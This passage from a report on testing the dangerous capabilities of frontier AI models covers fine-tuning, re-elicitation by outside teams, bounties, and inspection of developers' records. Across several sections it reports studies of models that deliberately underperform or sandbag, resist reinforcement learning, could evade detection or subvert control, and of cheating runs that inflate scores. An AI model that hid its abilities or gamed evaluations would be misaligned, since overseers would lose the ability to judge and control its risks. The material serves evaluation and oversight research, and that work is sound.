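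OpenAI explained in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it asked outsiders to review the fine-tuning instead of repeating it because the work took so many resources. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI's guidelines limited to changes the company could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Reviewers could spot weaknesses in the method but could not find out whether another team would have reached a higher score.

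### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

When fine-tuning adds little, as it did in hacking, the model may lack the skill or the training may have failed to bring it out. Researchers can test the training by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether the training recovers it.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models, which imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

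When a weaker model wrote the examples, the locked model improved but often stayed well below its real ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore questioned tests in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably, because it cannot reward good answers that the model never produces.

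Later researchers made the hidden abilities harder to find. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team classified one of the five models correctly in a phase without training, and two after a further 80 person-hours in which it could train the models.

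The investigators did badly at naming the sandbagging models, but fine-tuning on a single correct example from a test restored both models' full performance on it. One model underperformed widely, and the other, called Oak, underperformed only on a hacking test. Training on a different test worked for the first model but not for Oak, and anti-refusal training did not restore either model's performance. The investigators ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test and judged Oak harmless. The researchers found afterwards that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

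Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the good answers that training would strengthen. One model passed about 65% of coding tests in ordinary conditions and about 20% when cued to underperform. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower score, but supervised training, in which the model learns from examples of good work, quickly raised it to the ordinary level. A smaller model wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only the good ones. Weak models may therefore be able to supply useful examples if someone can tell which of their answers are right.

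These experiments help us interpret OpenAI's hacking result. If gpt-oss had been hiding its ability, reinforcement learning alone might have missed it. But Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training on a stronger model's successful solutions, and none of their additional methods raised the score by more than four points. This makes hidden hacking ability less likely, though the supervised examples came from easier exercises than those in the final test.

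A rule that only requires testing a fine-tuned version is too vague to deal with sandbagging. A developer could satisfy it by removing refusals, which did not help with the models in the contest. METR's minimum of general training might also miss a model like Oak, although METR's procedure gives testers another chance to catch it when they try to train away failures on practice tasks. The evidence supports a more specific rule requiring supervised training on correct examples of the same kind of task as the test.

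A standard could also make METR's optional check with a password-locked model compulsory, and have a separate team try to recover the hidden ability. If *l* is the score with the ability locked, *u* the unlocked score and *e* the score after the team's training, the share recovered is:

(*e* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

For the coding model that Jang and colleagues built, *l* is about 20% and *u* is about 65%. Training that raised the score to 56% would recover 80% of the hidden ability. A regulator could require training to recover a minimum share of the hidden ability before it accepts a low score from the real model as evidence of inability.

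A method that passes this check could still fail on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Researchers add the lock through brief training, which further training may easily undo. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking models that had learned the locked behaviour from the start took two to four times as many examples. Both later teams warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models can reason about holding back during training if they know enough about their situation, but they seldom acted on that reasoning.

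Testers may also lack good examples of the most dangerous skills. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write a demonstration. Testers would then have to use reinforcement learning or collect the model's own occasional successes, and a model that sandbags consistently would not produce any.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Critics of mandatory fine-tuning can point out that training may create the ability it is supposed to measure. For instance, the password raised Oak's score by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35. The additional 22 points probably came partly from new skill. Some may also have come from a selection effect, because the researchers kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the test itself.

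Models that were not hiding capabilities also improved. One gained 10 points on hard science questions. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training on one winning game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. A developer could keep such memorisation from inflating a result by using new tasks for the final score.

For a rule-out claim, whether training taught the model a skill or revealed one it already had matters only if the relevant attackers could not do the same training. Someone who holds the weights can do either, so testers should count both kinds of gain, up to what the assumed attacker could achieve. If a criminal group could raise the model's score by 20 points with $100,000 of training, that gain is part of the risk even if the model did not have the skill before.

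If attackers can only send prompts, testers need to limit how much fine-tuning teaches the model. They could train it on a handful of examples and give the same training to an older model whose abilities they know well. If the new model gains 25 points and the older one gains 10, the extra 15 points would be a reason to look for hidden ability, but not proof of it, since a more capable model may learn faster. Developers should report the scores before and after training, along with the number of examples, so that readers can judge how much the training could have taught.

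### Closed models

Users can fine-tune some models whose weights are secret, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI, for example, has offered it for GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing, recommends that evaluators get fine-tuning access wherever users have it.

If users cannot fine-tune the model and thieves are unlikely to get the weights, the case for extensive skill training is much weaker. Scores from a seven-figure training run would overstate what users could do. Light training is still worthwhile because it can stand in for a clever prompt that the testers missed but one of a million users might find, and because it is the most effective known remedy for sandbagging. If training on a few examples raises the score sharply, the developer should investigate before relying on the lower score.

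Testing a helpful-only version makes sense for closed models even if fine-tuning does not, because users can try jailbreaks. A rule-out claim is about what the model can do, so a developer can't support it by arguing that its safeguards now stop jailbreaks. A developer that relies on refusals to keep a capable model safe should treat the model as having crossed the threshold and show separately that the refusals withstand jailbreaks.

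### The risk of keeping a dangerous version

A model that refuses nothing is useful to criminals as well as testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. Leaked training data and records of successful methods could also help attackers.

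Stealing a test version trained for biology or hacking can add more risk than stealing a helpful-only version. A thief with the release version's weights can remove its refusals, so stealing the helpful-only weights saves little work. The trained version may contain the results of expert work that the thief could not reproduce. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions.

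Someone with stolen login details, however, can only send prompts to a closed model and cannot retrain it, so access to a helpful-only version removes a real obstacle for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts with no more access than they need, and log the evaluators' activity. Evaluators could also work on the developer's premises.

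A developer could delete the most dangerous versions after testing. This would reduce the risk of theft, but outsiders could no longer repeat the test without redoing the training. For skill-trained versions, deleting the weights and keeping the training records would be a reasonable compromise if the developer protects the records as carefully as it protected the weights. Helpful-only versions are more useful to keep, because testers need them whenever better tools appear.

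### What outside testers can get

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators and match each to one of the Code's standards.

| Level | Main access to the model | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Helpful-only version, checkpoints, written reasoning, and the option to switch off safety filters | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and the probabilities of the model's output tokens | State of the art |
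| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to internal calculations and control over how training scores the model | More innovative |

Under this scheme, an evaluator at AL1 could deal with refusals but would need AL2 to carry out the supervised training that worked best against sandbagging. The extra control at AL3 would allow more specialised searches for hidden abilities.

The case for AL1 as a legal minimum is partly inferred from the Code's requirement that signatories give outside evaluators the least restricted model versions for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that the same should apply before release because the security risks and costs are probably similar. They classify fine-tuning as state of the art because AI companies have previously let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data.

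These labels are a better guide to what the Code may require than to what evaluators usually receive. Charnock and colleagues include at least 20 business days of testing in AL1, which is longer than outside testers usually get. They acknowledge that they relied on public information, that companies may give more access than they disclose, and that others could read the Code differently. Embedded evaluators may have better access than the paper describes.

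Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because evaluators can fine-tune a model through a controlled connection without receiving its weights. The developer would still need staff to set up the connection and monitor it for misuse, and the evaluator would need time to use it. In the sandbagging contest, the investigators were allowed to train Oak and had a method that would have worked, but they ran out of time before finishing the software to apply it.

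## Independent attempts to beat a developer's reported scores

Testers can still pick a poor scaffold even when the developer gives them enough days, tokens and training. An outcome standard would catch this through independent re-elicitation, in which a separate, competent team tries to raise the same model's score by more than a stated margin.

In its 2024 guidelines, METR suggested having another team try to beat the reported scores, as a check on the declaration that testers make at the end of their work. It did not define what counts as a significant improvement or specify how much time and access the other team should have.

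Re-elicitation goes further than replication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes replication as re-running a developer's tests to confirm that the results are reproducible. This can expose bugs and scoring errors, but a team that reuses a bad prompt will get the same low score. The Forum also describes open-ended assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods. These are closer to re-elicitation, but if the outsiders also choose their own tasks, their score can't be compared directly with the developer's.

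### Scores that others have beaten

The best-documented early case is Naptime, a scaffold built by Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's security research team. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, from 5% to 100%. In the original test, Meta's CyberSecEval 2, models saw a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would exploit or crash it, without writing out any reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Glazunov and Brand also allowed ten attempts, but extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%.

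A headline comparison can also exaggerate what a scaffold adds. On a harder set of memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 76%. But some of the programs had an unintended weakness that was easy to trigger, and Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that made crashes easier to detect. When they removed the weakness and gave both methods the new tool and 20 attempts, Meta's prompt scored 32% and Naptime 55%. The scaffold itself therefore added 23 points rather than 60.

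Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported solving 81 of 85, but with newer models from OpenAI. Their results for GPT-4o alone give a fairer comparison. It solved 26 tasks in a basic scaffold with one attempt, 43 with ten attempts, and 79 in Palisade's best scaffold with five. The better scaffold had the model reason before each action, make a plan and use common hacking tools, and it allowed 30 steps instead of 10. Turtayev and colleagues thought the reasoning step helped most. Removing the planning, the added tools or the extra steps, one at a time, lowered their best agent's score only from 81 to 77 or 78. A few successes may come from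 memory or guessing, since an agent told to submit answers without doing the work got nine right.

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, the team that runs its leaderboard reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its standard scaffold. Within about a week, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%. Correcting grading errors raised the score to 95%. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the cost of the Claude Code run as $87, compared with $153 to $169 for the runs that scored 42%.

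Claude Code did not help every model. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the standard scaffold and 42% in Claude Code. The leaderboard team does not know why, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, although METR had already got 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, so the 0.30 gap may not be entirely due to elicitation. But the gap is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between Sonnet 3.6 and its successor, which scored 0.24. Stein-Perlman also notes that Google DeepMind raised a score on its own AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

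| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Main difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 100% | Reasoning, tools, ten attempts |
| CyberSecEval 2, harder memory flaws, corrected | GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 55% | Reasoning and tools |
| InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | Reasoning, planning, tools, more steps, five attempts |
| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | Claude Code scaffold |
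| RE-Bench, part | Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Unclear, possibly different scoring |

People are more likely to publish an attempt that succeeds than one that fails, so these cases can't show how common large gaps are. A large gap also doesn't mean the model was dangerous. Even after their results, Glazunov and Brand thought models had to improve substantially before they could make a difference to security researchers' daily work.

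### Attempts that found little more

METR (2026) checked whether its simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance. A researcher there ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared their time horizons with METR's earlier estimates. The researcher resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, so neither was clearly better. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code to 32 million hardly changed the result.

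Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled when the model ran in Claude Code, so METR's scaffold evidently suited the model and the tasks better than the CORE-Bench scaffold did. If outsiders fail to beat a developer's score on one test, the developer therefore can't assume they would fail on its other tests. METR's check was also fairly light, and the researcher thought small changes to the commercial scaffolds, such as prompts not to give up early, might improve results moderately.

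Outsiders reached different conclusions about GPT-5's hacking ability. OpenAI had found it about as good as its predecessor, o3. Irregular, which evaluated the model with OpenAI, concluded that it was smarter than earlier models but still not a dependable tool for attackers. XBOW, a company that sells automated hacking tests, was far more impressed. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that XBOW's agent passed 79% of an internal benchmark with GPT-5, up from 55% with a mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

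The XBOW test used different tasks from OpenAI's and compared GPT-5 with other models in XBOW's own scaffold, so it did not beat OpenAI's score. XBOW also had a product to promote, and said it did not dispute OpenAI's assessment. But its result was a good reason to try re-elicitation, which someone could have done by running GPT-5 in XBOW's scaffold on OpenAI's tests.

METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was in line with the existing trend. But it based its overall judgement partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and expected capabilities, so its agreement with OpenAI is not fully independent evidence.

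### A reported 30% and a second team's 38%

Suppose a developer reports a score of 30%, the capability threshold is 50%, and a second team gets 38%. The attainable score *C* is then at least 38%, and the elicitation gap is at least 8 points. The developer's rule-out claim still stands, but its margin falls from 20 points to 12.

Whether the developer tried hard enough depends on the improvement that the standard tolerates. With a tolerance of 5 points, the elicitation was inadequate. With 10, it was adequate. This is a separate question from whether the claim is true. A developer that reported 46% would pass a 5-point tolerance if the second team got 51%, even though the model had crossed the threshold. If *s*₂ is the second team's score and *d* the tolerance, a standard needs two conditions:

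*s*₂ − *s* ≤ *d* and *s*₂ < *T*

A developer that fails only the first condition should report the higher score and keep working, since a team that missed 8 points may have missed more. Suppose each further team would find a fixed fraction *r* of the previous team's gain. The score would then approach:

38 + 8*r* / (1 − *r*)

If each gain is half the last, the score levels off at 46% and the claim holds. If *r*, the ratio of each gain to the last, is 0.6 or more, the score reaches or approaches 50%. Nobody has measured *r*, but a third team's attempt could give a rough estimate. If that team added 5 points or more, the developer should stop relying on the claim.

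Chance could also produce an 8-point gain. Suppose that, on 100 tasks, the second team's agent solves 10 that the developer's agent failed but fails 2 that the developer's agent solved. If the agents were equally good, a difference this large would arise only about 4% of the time. If the second team's agent instead solves 20 new tasks and loses 12, the net gain is still 8 points, but chance would produce a difference this large about 22% of the time. Researchers can check this with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two agents differ. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a study of scaffolds built by AI models, applied the test to a scaffold that fixed 1,717 errors and introduced 105.

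The two cases also imply different risks. Together, the agents solved 40 different tasks in the first case and 50 in the second, which is exactly the threshold. An attacker with both scaffolds might do as well, but the combined figure counts two attempts at every task, so it is a fair comparison only if the threshold also allows two attempts. Teams should publish results for each task so that others can calculate the combined score.

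### What to settle before the second team starts

The second team may score higher because it overfitted its scaffold to the developer's test questions, or because it used new questions that were easier. An organiser can avoid both problems by giving the teams the same practice tasks and then running their finished agents on tasks that neither has seen.

The second team needs at least the access that the developer's testers had, including the same model version, any version without refusals and the ability to fine-tune. It also needs to know how the developer elicited its scores, but published reports are a poor guide to this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that every model report it examined was weak at listing elicitation conditions in detail.

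Seeing the developer's methods can also lead the second team to make the same mistakes. One solution is for the team to work without the developer's records for the first half of its time, then read them. It could then try its own ideas without wasting the whole period on methods the developer had already tested.

The agreement should also fix the number of tester-days, the token budget and the cutoff date for eligible tools. If the second team uses more tokens than the developer did, it should report the resulting score separately, so that readers can tell whether a better scaffold or a larger budget caused the improvement.

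Scoring rules need the same precision, because a second team could otherwise beat a developer's score without improving the model's performance. eWeek reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending only on how cheating runs were treated. If the second team finds a grading error, the organiser should correct both scores. On CORE-Bench, 17 of the 53 points between the first and last scores came from corrections to the test.

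A developer that pays for an independent attempt benefits if it fails, so the developer should at least agree the fee in advance and pay it whatever the result. A bonus for a large improvement would give the team a reason to keep trying, but also a reason to exploit errors in the test. The organiser would need to check the winning runs before paying the bonus.

### What a failed attempt shows

A failure is strong evidence only if the team would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Let *p* be the probability, before the attempt, that the claim is false, and *q* the chance that the team would discover this if so. Assuming the team never wrongly reports a score above the threshold, the probability after a failed attempt is:

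*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p* is 40%. If a well-equipped team would find the problem nine times out of ten, its failure to find it lowers the probability to about 6%. A team with a week and a slow connection might find it only one time in ten, so its failure lowers the probability only to 37.5%, which provides little reassurance.

An organiser could estimate *q* by first testing the team on an older model that the organiser knows can score much higher than it does in a weak scaffold. The organiser would give the team the model in that scaffold, along with the low score, and measure how much of the gap the team closes. A team that closes little of the gap shouldn't serve as the check on a new model.

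Even a capable team can fail because its scaffold does not suit the model. *DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that every fine-tuned model it tested did worse in at least one scaffold it had not trained with. An outside team that uses its own scaffold may therefore start at a disadvantage. It should also run the developer's scaffold to see which works better.

Two good teams can also overlook the same things, because they read the same papers and may use the same AI tools to write their scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* suggests that variety may help. Its best scaffolds fixed overlapping but different sets of errors, and a group of scaffolds together fixed 97% of the errors the model made without a scaffold. The errors that no scaffold fixed are harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to do those tasks, or all the designs may have lacked the same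 useful idea.

A model could also mislead both teams by deliberately underperforming if it recognises their tests. METR (2026) raises a related concern in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, that future models showing much less bad behaviour may have learned to evade detection. METR says outsiders could not rule this out in an ordinary pre-release test without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Hiring a second team with the same limited access would not solve this.

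### When a later success shows negligence

A higher score months after release may reflect new tools or new models. In a RAND study, people had eight hours to try hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

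Both the models and the software had changed by the time of the later result, so it doesn't show that the first study was careless. To find out how much the scaffold mattered, someone would have to run the 2025 models in Claude Code. If they still failed, the newer models would be the likely explanation for the later result. If they succeeded, the next question would be whether a comparable scaffold was available when RAND ran the first study.

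The same distinction applies to a developer's rule-out claim. A second team should use only methods available before release to judge whether the developer's testers were negligent, and everything attackers can now get to judge whether the model is below the threshold today. A developer that passes the first test and fails the second has done nothing wrong, but it still needs to strengthen its safeguards.

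### Contracted teams, bounties and public results

A contracted team can work before release and use versions of the model that the public can't have, so only such a team can realistically challenge a developer's score on a weapons test that requires a model without refusals. This work is expensive. At €600 a day, 160 tester-days cost €96,000 before computing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do such work, and that assessors often concentrate replication on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The same priorities would make sense for re-elicitation.

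An elicitation bounty offers a prize to anyone who gets a better result. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers pilot bounties for safety problems, partly to help verify or refute developers' claims. Palisade tried a version for hacking in March 2025, which Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The competition had 20 challenges, lasted 48 hours and offered a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade chose the difficulty so that one of its existing agents would solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents that took part solved 19.

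Those four agents took very different amounts of work to build. One team spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while another spent 17. Palisade's own successful entry was standard Claude Code with a prompt for hacking puzzles. Under a rule based on hours, the first team's effort would have ranked far above the other two, although all three got the same score.

Recruitment was less successful. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though one uninvited company joined. The prizes were also small for the work. According to *CAI* (2025), the team that had spent 500 hours won $750, or $1.50 an hour, so it must have had other reasons to build its agent.

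Only two AI teams entered a second, larger competition later that month. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved between two and five. About two-thirds of the challenges required agents to interact with other machines, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. If the other team had not entered, AI would have looked far less capable. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence unless the organiser knows how many skilled teams tried and for how long.

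Palisade also let teams choose their models, so its competitions measured what AI in general could do. A bounty that tests a rule-out claim would have to specify one model. It could use only a version the developer is willing to give to strangers, and tasks that are safe to publish. These conditions are much easier to meet for hacking puzzles than for tasks about biological weapons.

Public results after release cost the developer nothing and draw on many more people. They arrive too late to prevent a release, and some come from companies with products to sell, but they can come quickly. The CORE-Bench team confirmed Carlini's result in three days. A standard could require developers to publish enough detail for outsiders to attempt the same test, and to re-run it within a fixed time if someone reports a score that exceeds theirs by more than the tolerance. Without the re-run requirement,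 a developer could leave its original score in the system card after someone else had shown it was too low.

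## Inspecting the record and enforcing a standard

A second team's attempt to beat a score is the most direct check on elicitation, but few organisations can do this work. An inspector could instead examine the records from the developer's own tests. This takes less time and does not require giving anyone else a dangerous version of the model, but the inspector has to judge the work without redoing it.

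### What the records can establish

| Record | What an inspector can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of test runs | Refusals, broken tools, runs that hit the token limit | Whether a different approach would have worked |
| Log of configurations tried | Which prompts and scaffolds the testers compared, and how the score moved | Whether they overlooked a better one |
| Token and compute records | The budget for each attempt | Whether the agent used it well |
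| Staff and access records | Who tested which checkpoint, and for how long | How good their ideas were |
| Plan registered before testing | Whether testers changed a threshold or scoring rule after seeing results | Whether the plan was ambitious enough |

The records are more useful together than separately. Suppose a developer reports a score of 34% against a threshold of 50%. The log shows that testers tried only two scaffolds, the transcripts show that a third of the failed runs ended at the token limit, and the staff records show that the engineer who built the better scaffold moved to another project after a week. Together, these facts give the inspector good reason to ask for longer runs and more work on that scaffold, although they don't prove that the model can score higher.

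An inspector also has to know that the records are complete. A developer could leave out a configuration that scored 52% and submit only those that scored below the threshold. Software that logs every run automatically would make this harder, especially if the developer sends an outsider a hash of the log each day so that later changes are detectable.

### METR's review of OpenAI's fine-tuning

METR inspected OpenAI's plan for the worst-case test of gpt-oss without running the model. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had already gone through malicious fine-tuning. METR and other outside reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the recommendations, so it could still act on them.

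Seven of METR's 17 recommendations concerned elicitation, and OpenAI adopted five of them. For example, METR wanted the biology training to more closely resemble the test on faulty laboratory protocols. That test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI responded by adding protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. It also described the resources it assumed an attacker would have and showed how much of the improvement came from removing refusals. METR asked for plots of score against test-time compute in both biology and hacking, but OpenAI published them for one test.

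The review was less successful on thresholds. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, their rationale, or the registration procedure. Without the threshold, a reviewer cannot calculate the developer's margin, and so cannot judge how large an elicitation gap would make the rule-out claim false. Someone outside the company also needs to hold a copy of the thresholds for registration to protect against later changes.

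METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. METR kept its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. Readers therefore know which recommendations OpenAI accepted but cannot fully trace how the work changed.

Other reviews have depended heavily on trust. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

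Inspection can still change what a company says. METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, then an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the update. The section drew on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised in public. METR indicated where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

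### Documentation and outside evaluators under the Code

The EU's Code requires signatories to create much of the record that an inspector would need. Their report to the AI Office on each model must describe how they elicited its capabilities, how they scored the tests, and what access and resources the testers had. Signatories must also keep detailed documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and record why they considered a chosen method state of the art. They send the full report to the Office but need to publish only a summary, and only if this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

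The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These show what a typical run looked like, but they are too few to measure how often something went wrong. If a fraction *f* of the runs failed for a reason that a small fix would remove, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one of them is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

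If the problem affected 10% of runs, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one example. The inspector would need 29 samples for a 95% chance, and a single example would not show whether the problem affected 2% or 20% of runs. The AI Office can request more samples, and it would need to whenever a rule-out claim depended on how the developer had sorted its failures.

Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, who must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. A signatory does not need them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

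A signatory that uses this waiver must explain itself to the AI Office and take account of the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It should therefore demand a larger margin in the rule-out formula, but the appendix does not specify how much larger. The waiver is a sensible response to a shortage of evaluators, but it also weakens the incentive to end that shortage, because a developer may offer terms that no qualified evaluator accepts and then use the waiver.

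Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators test the model but do not have to audit the developer's own elicitation. A signatory could therefore comply by hiring a team that runs separate tests and never sees the configuration log. The AI Office is the only outside body with a clear right to request that log.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators could in principle read every record in the table and question the people who made them, but their first assignments mostly concern other subjects.

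Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. For elicitation, that gap includes the methods that testers tried and abandoned, which system cards seldom describe.

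METR's first results from this level of access concern how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with good access can therefore dispute a company's position on a threshold without running a competing test.

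Readers cannot retrace that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second reader would be most useful.

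OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The initial work (described in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR may design its own "elicitation experiments" on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it will use them to look for misaligned behaviour. Nobody has announced an assignment to check whether OpenAI tried hard enough to measure a dangerous capability.

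Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether evaluations can elicit a model's attempts to subvert control. A model that would subvert its developer's controls might also sandbag, so the findings could affect how much to trust a low capability score.

The other is Transluce's review, which is closer to an audit of records. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce's staff will judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, using transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, safety documents and the models' raw written reasoning. They can also run some of their own tests. The same arrangement would work for inspecting capability elicitation, though six weeks would probably cover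 only a few tests.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Before these programmes began, the AI Evaluator Forum set out five conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to be independent and keep editorial control, and for companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should disclose their methods and the terms of their access, and companies should not be able to retaliate against them for unwelcome findings. Evaluators should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

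OpenAI's pilot falls short of the last condition. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant further requests, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

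Conversations and messages about elicitation may matter as much as formal records. A log might show that testers stopped after three scaffolds, while one of them might have written in a message that a fourth looked promising but the launch date was too close. An inspector who sees only finished documents would probably miss that explanation.

The terms also limit what evaluators can publish. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information from Transluce's report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee will receive the full report. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Both evaluators can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. The Forum's letter would permit only time-limited redactions that protect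 critical interests such as security and intellectual property.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge their competence. She is writing about loss of control, where she thinks companies' claims are still too imprecise to verify. Capability scores are easier to check, and a developer could publish each configuration and its score without releasing prompts that would help an attacker.

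The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies well to elicitation. Giving an inspector a desk in the company's office and permission to read every transcript does not show that anyone compared the scaffolds properly. A useful report would state which tests the inspector examined, how many transcripts they read, which weaknesses they found and whether the developer corrected them.

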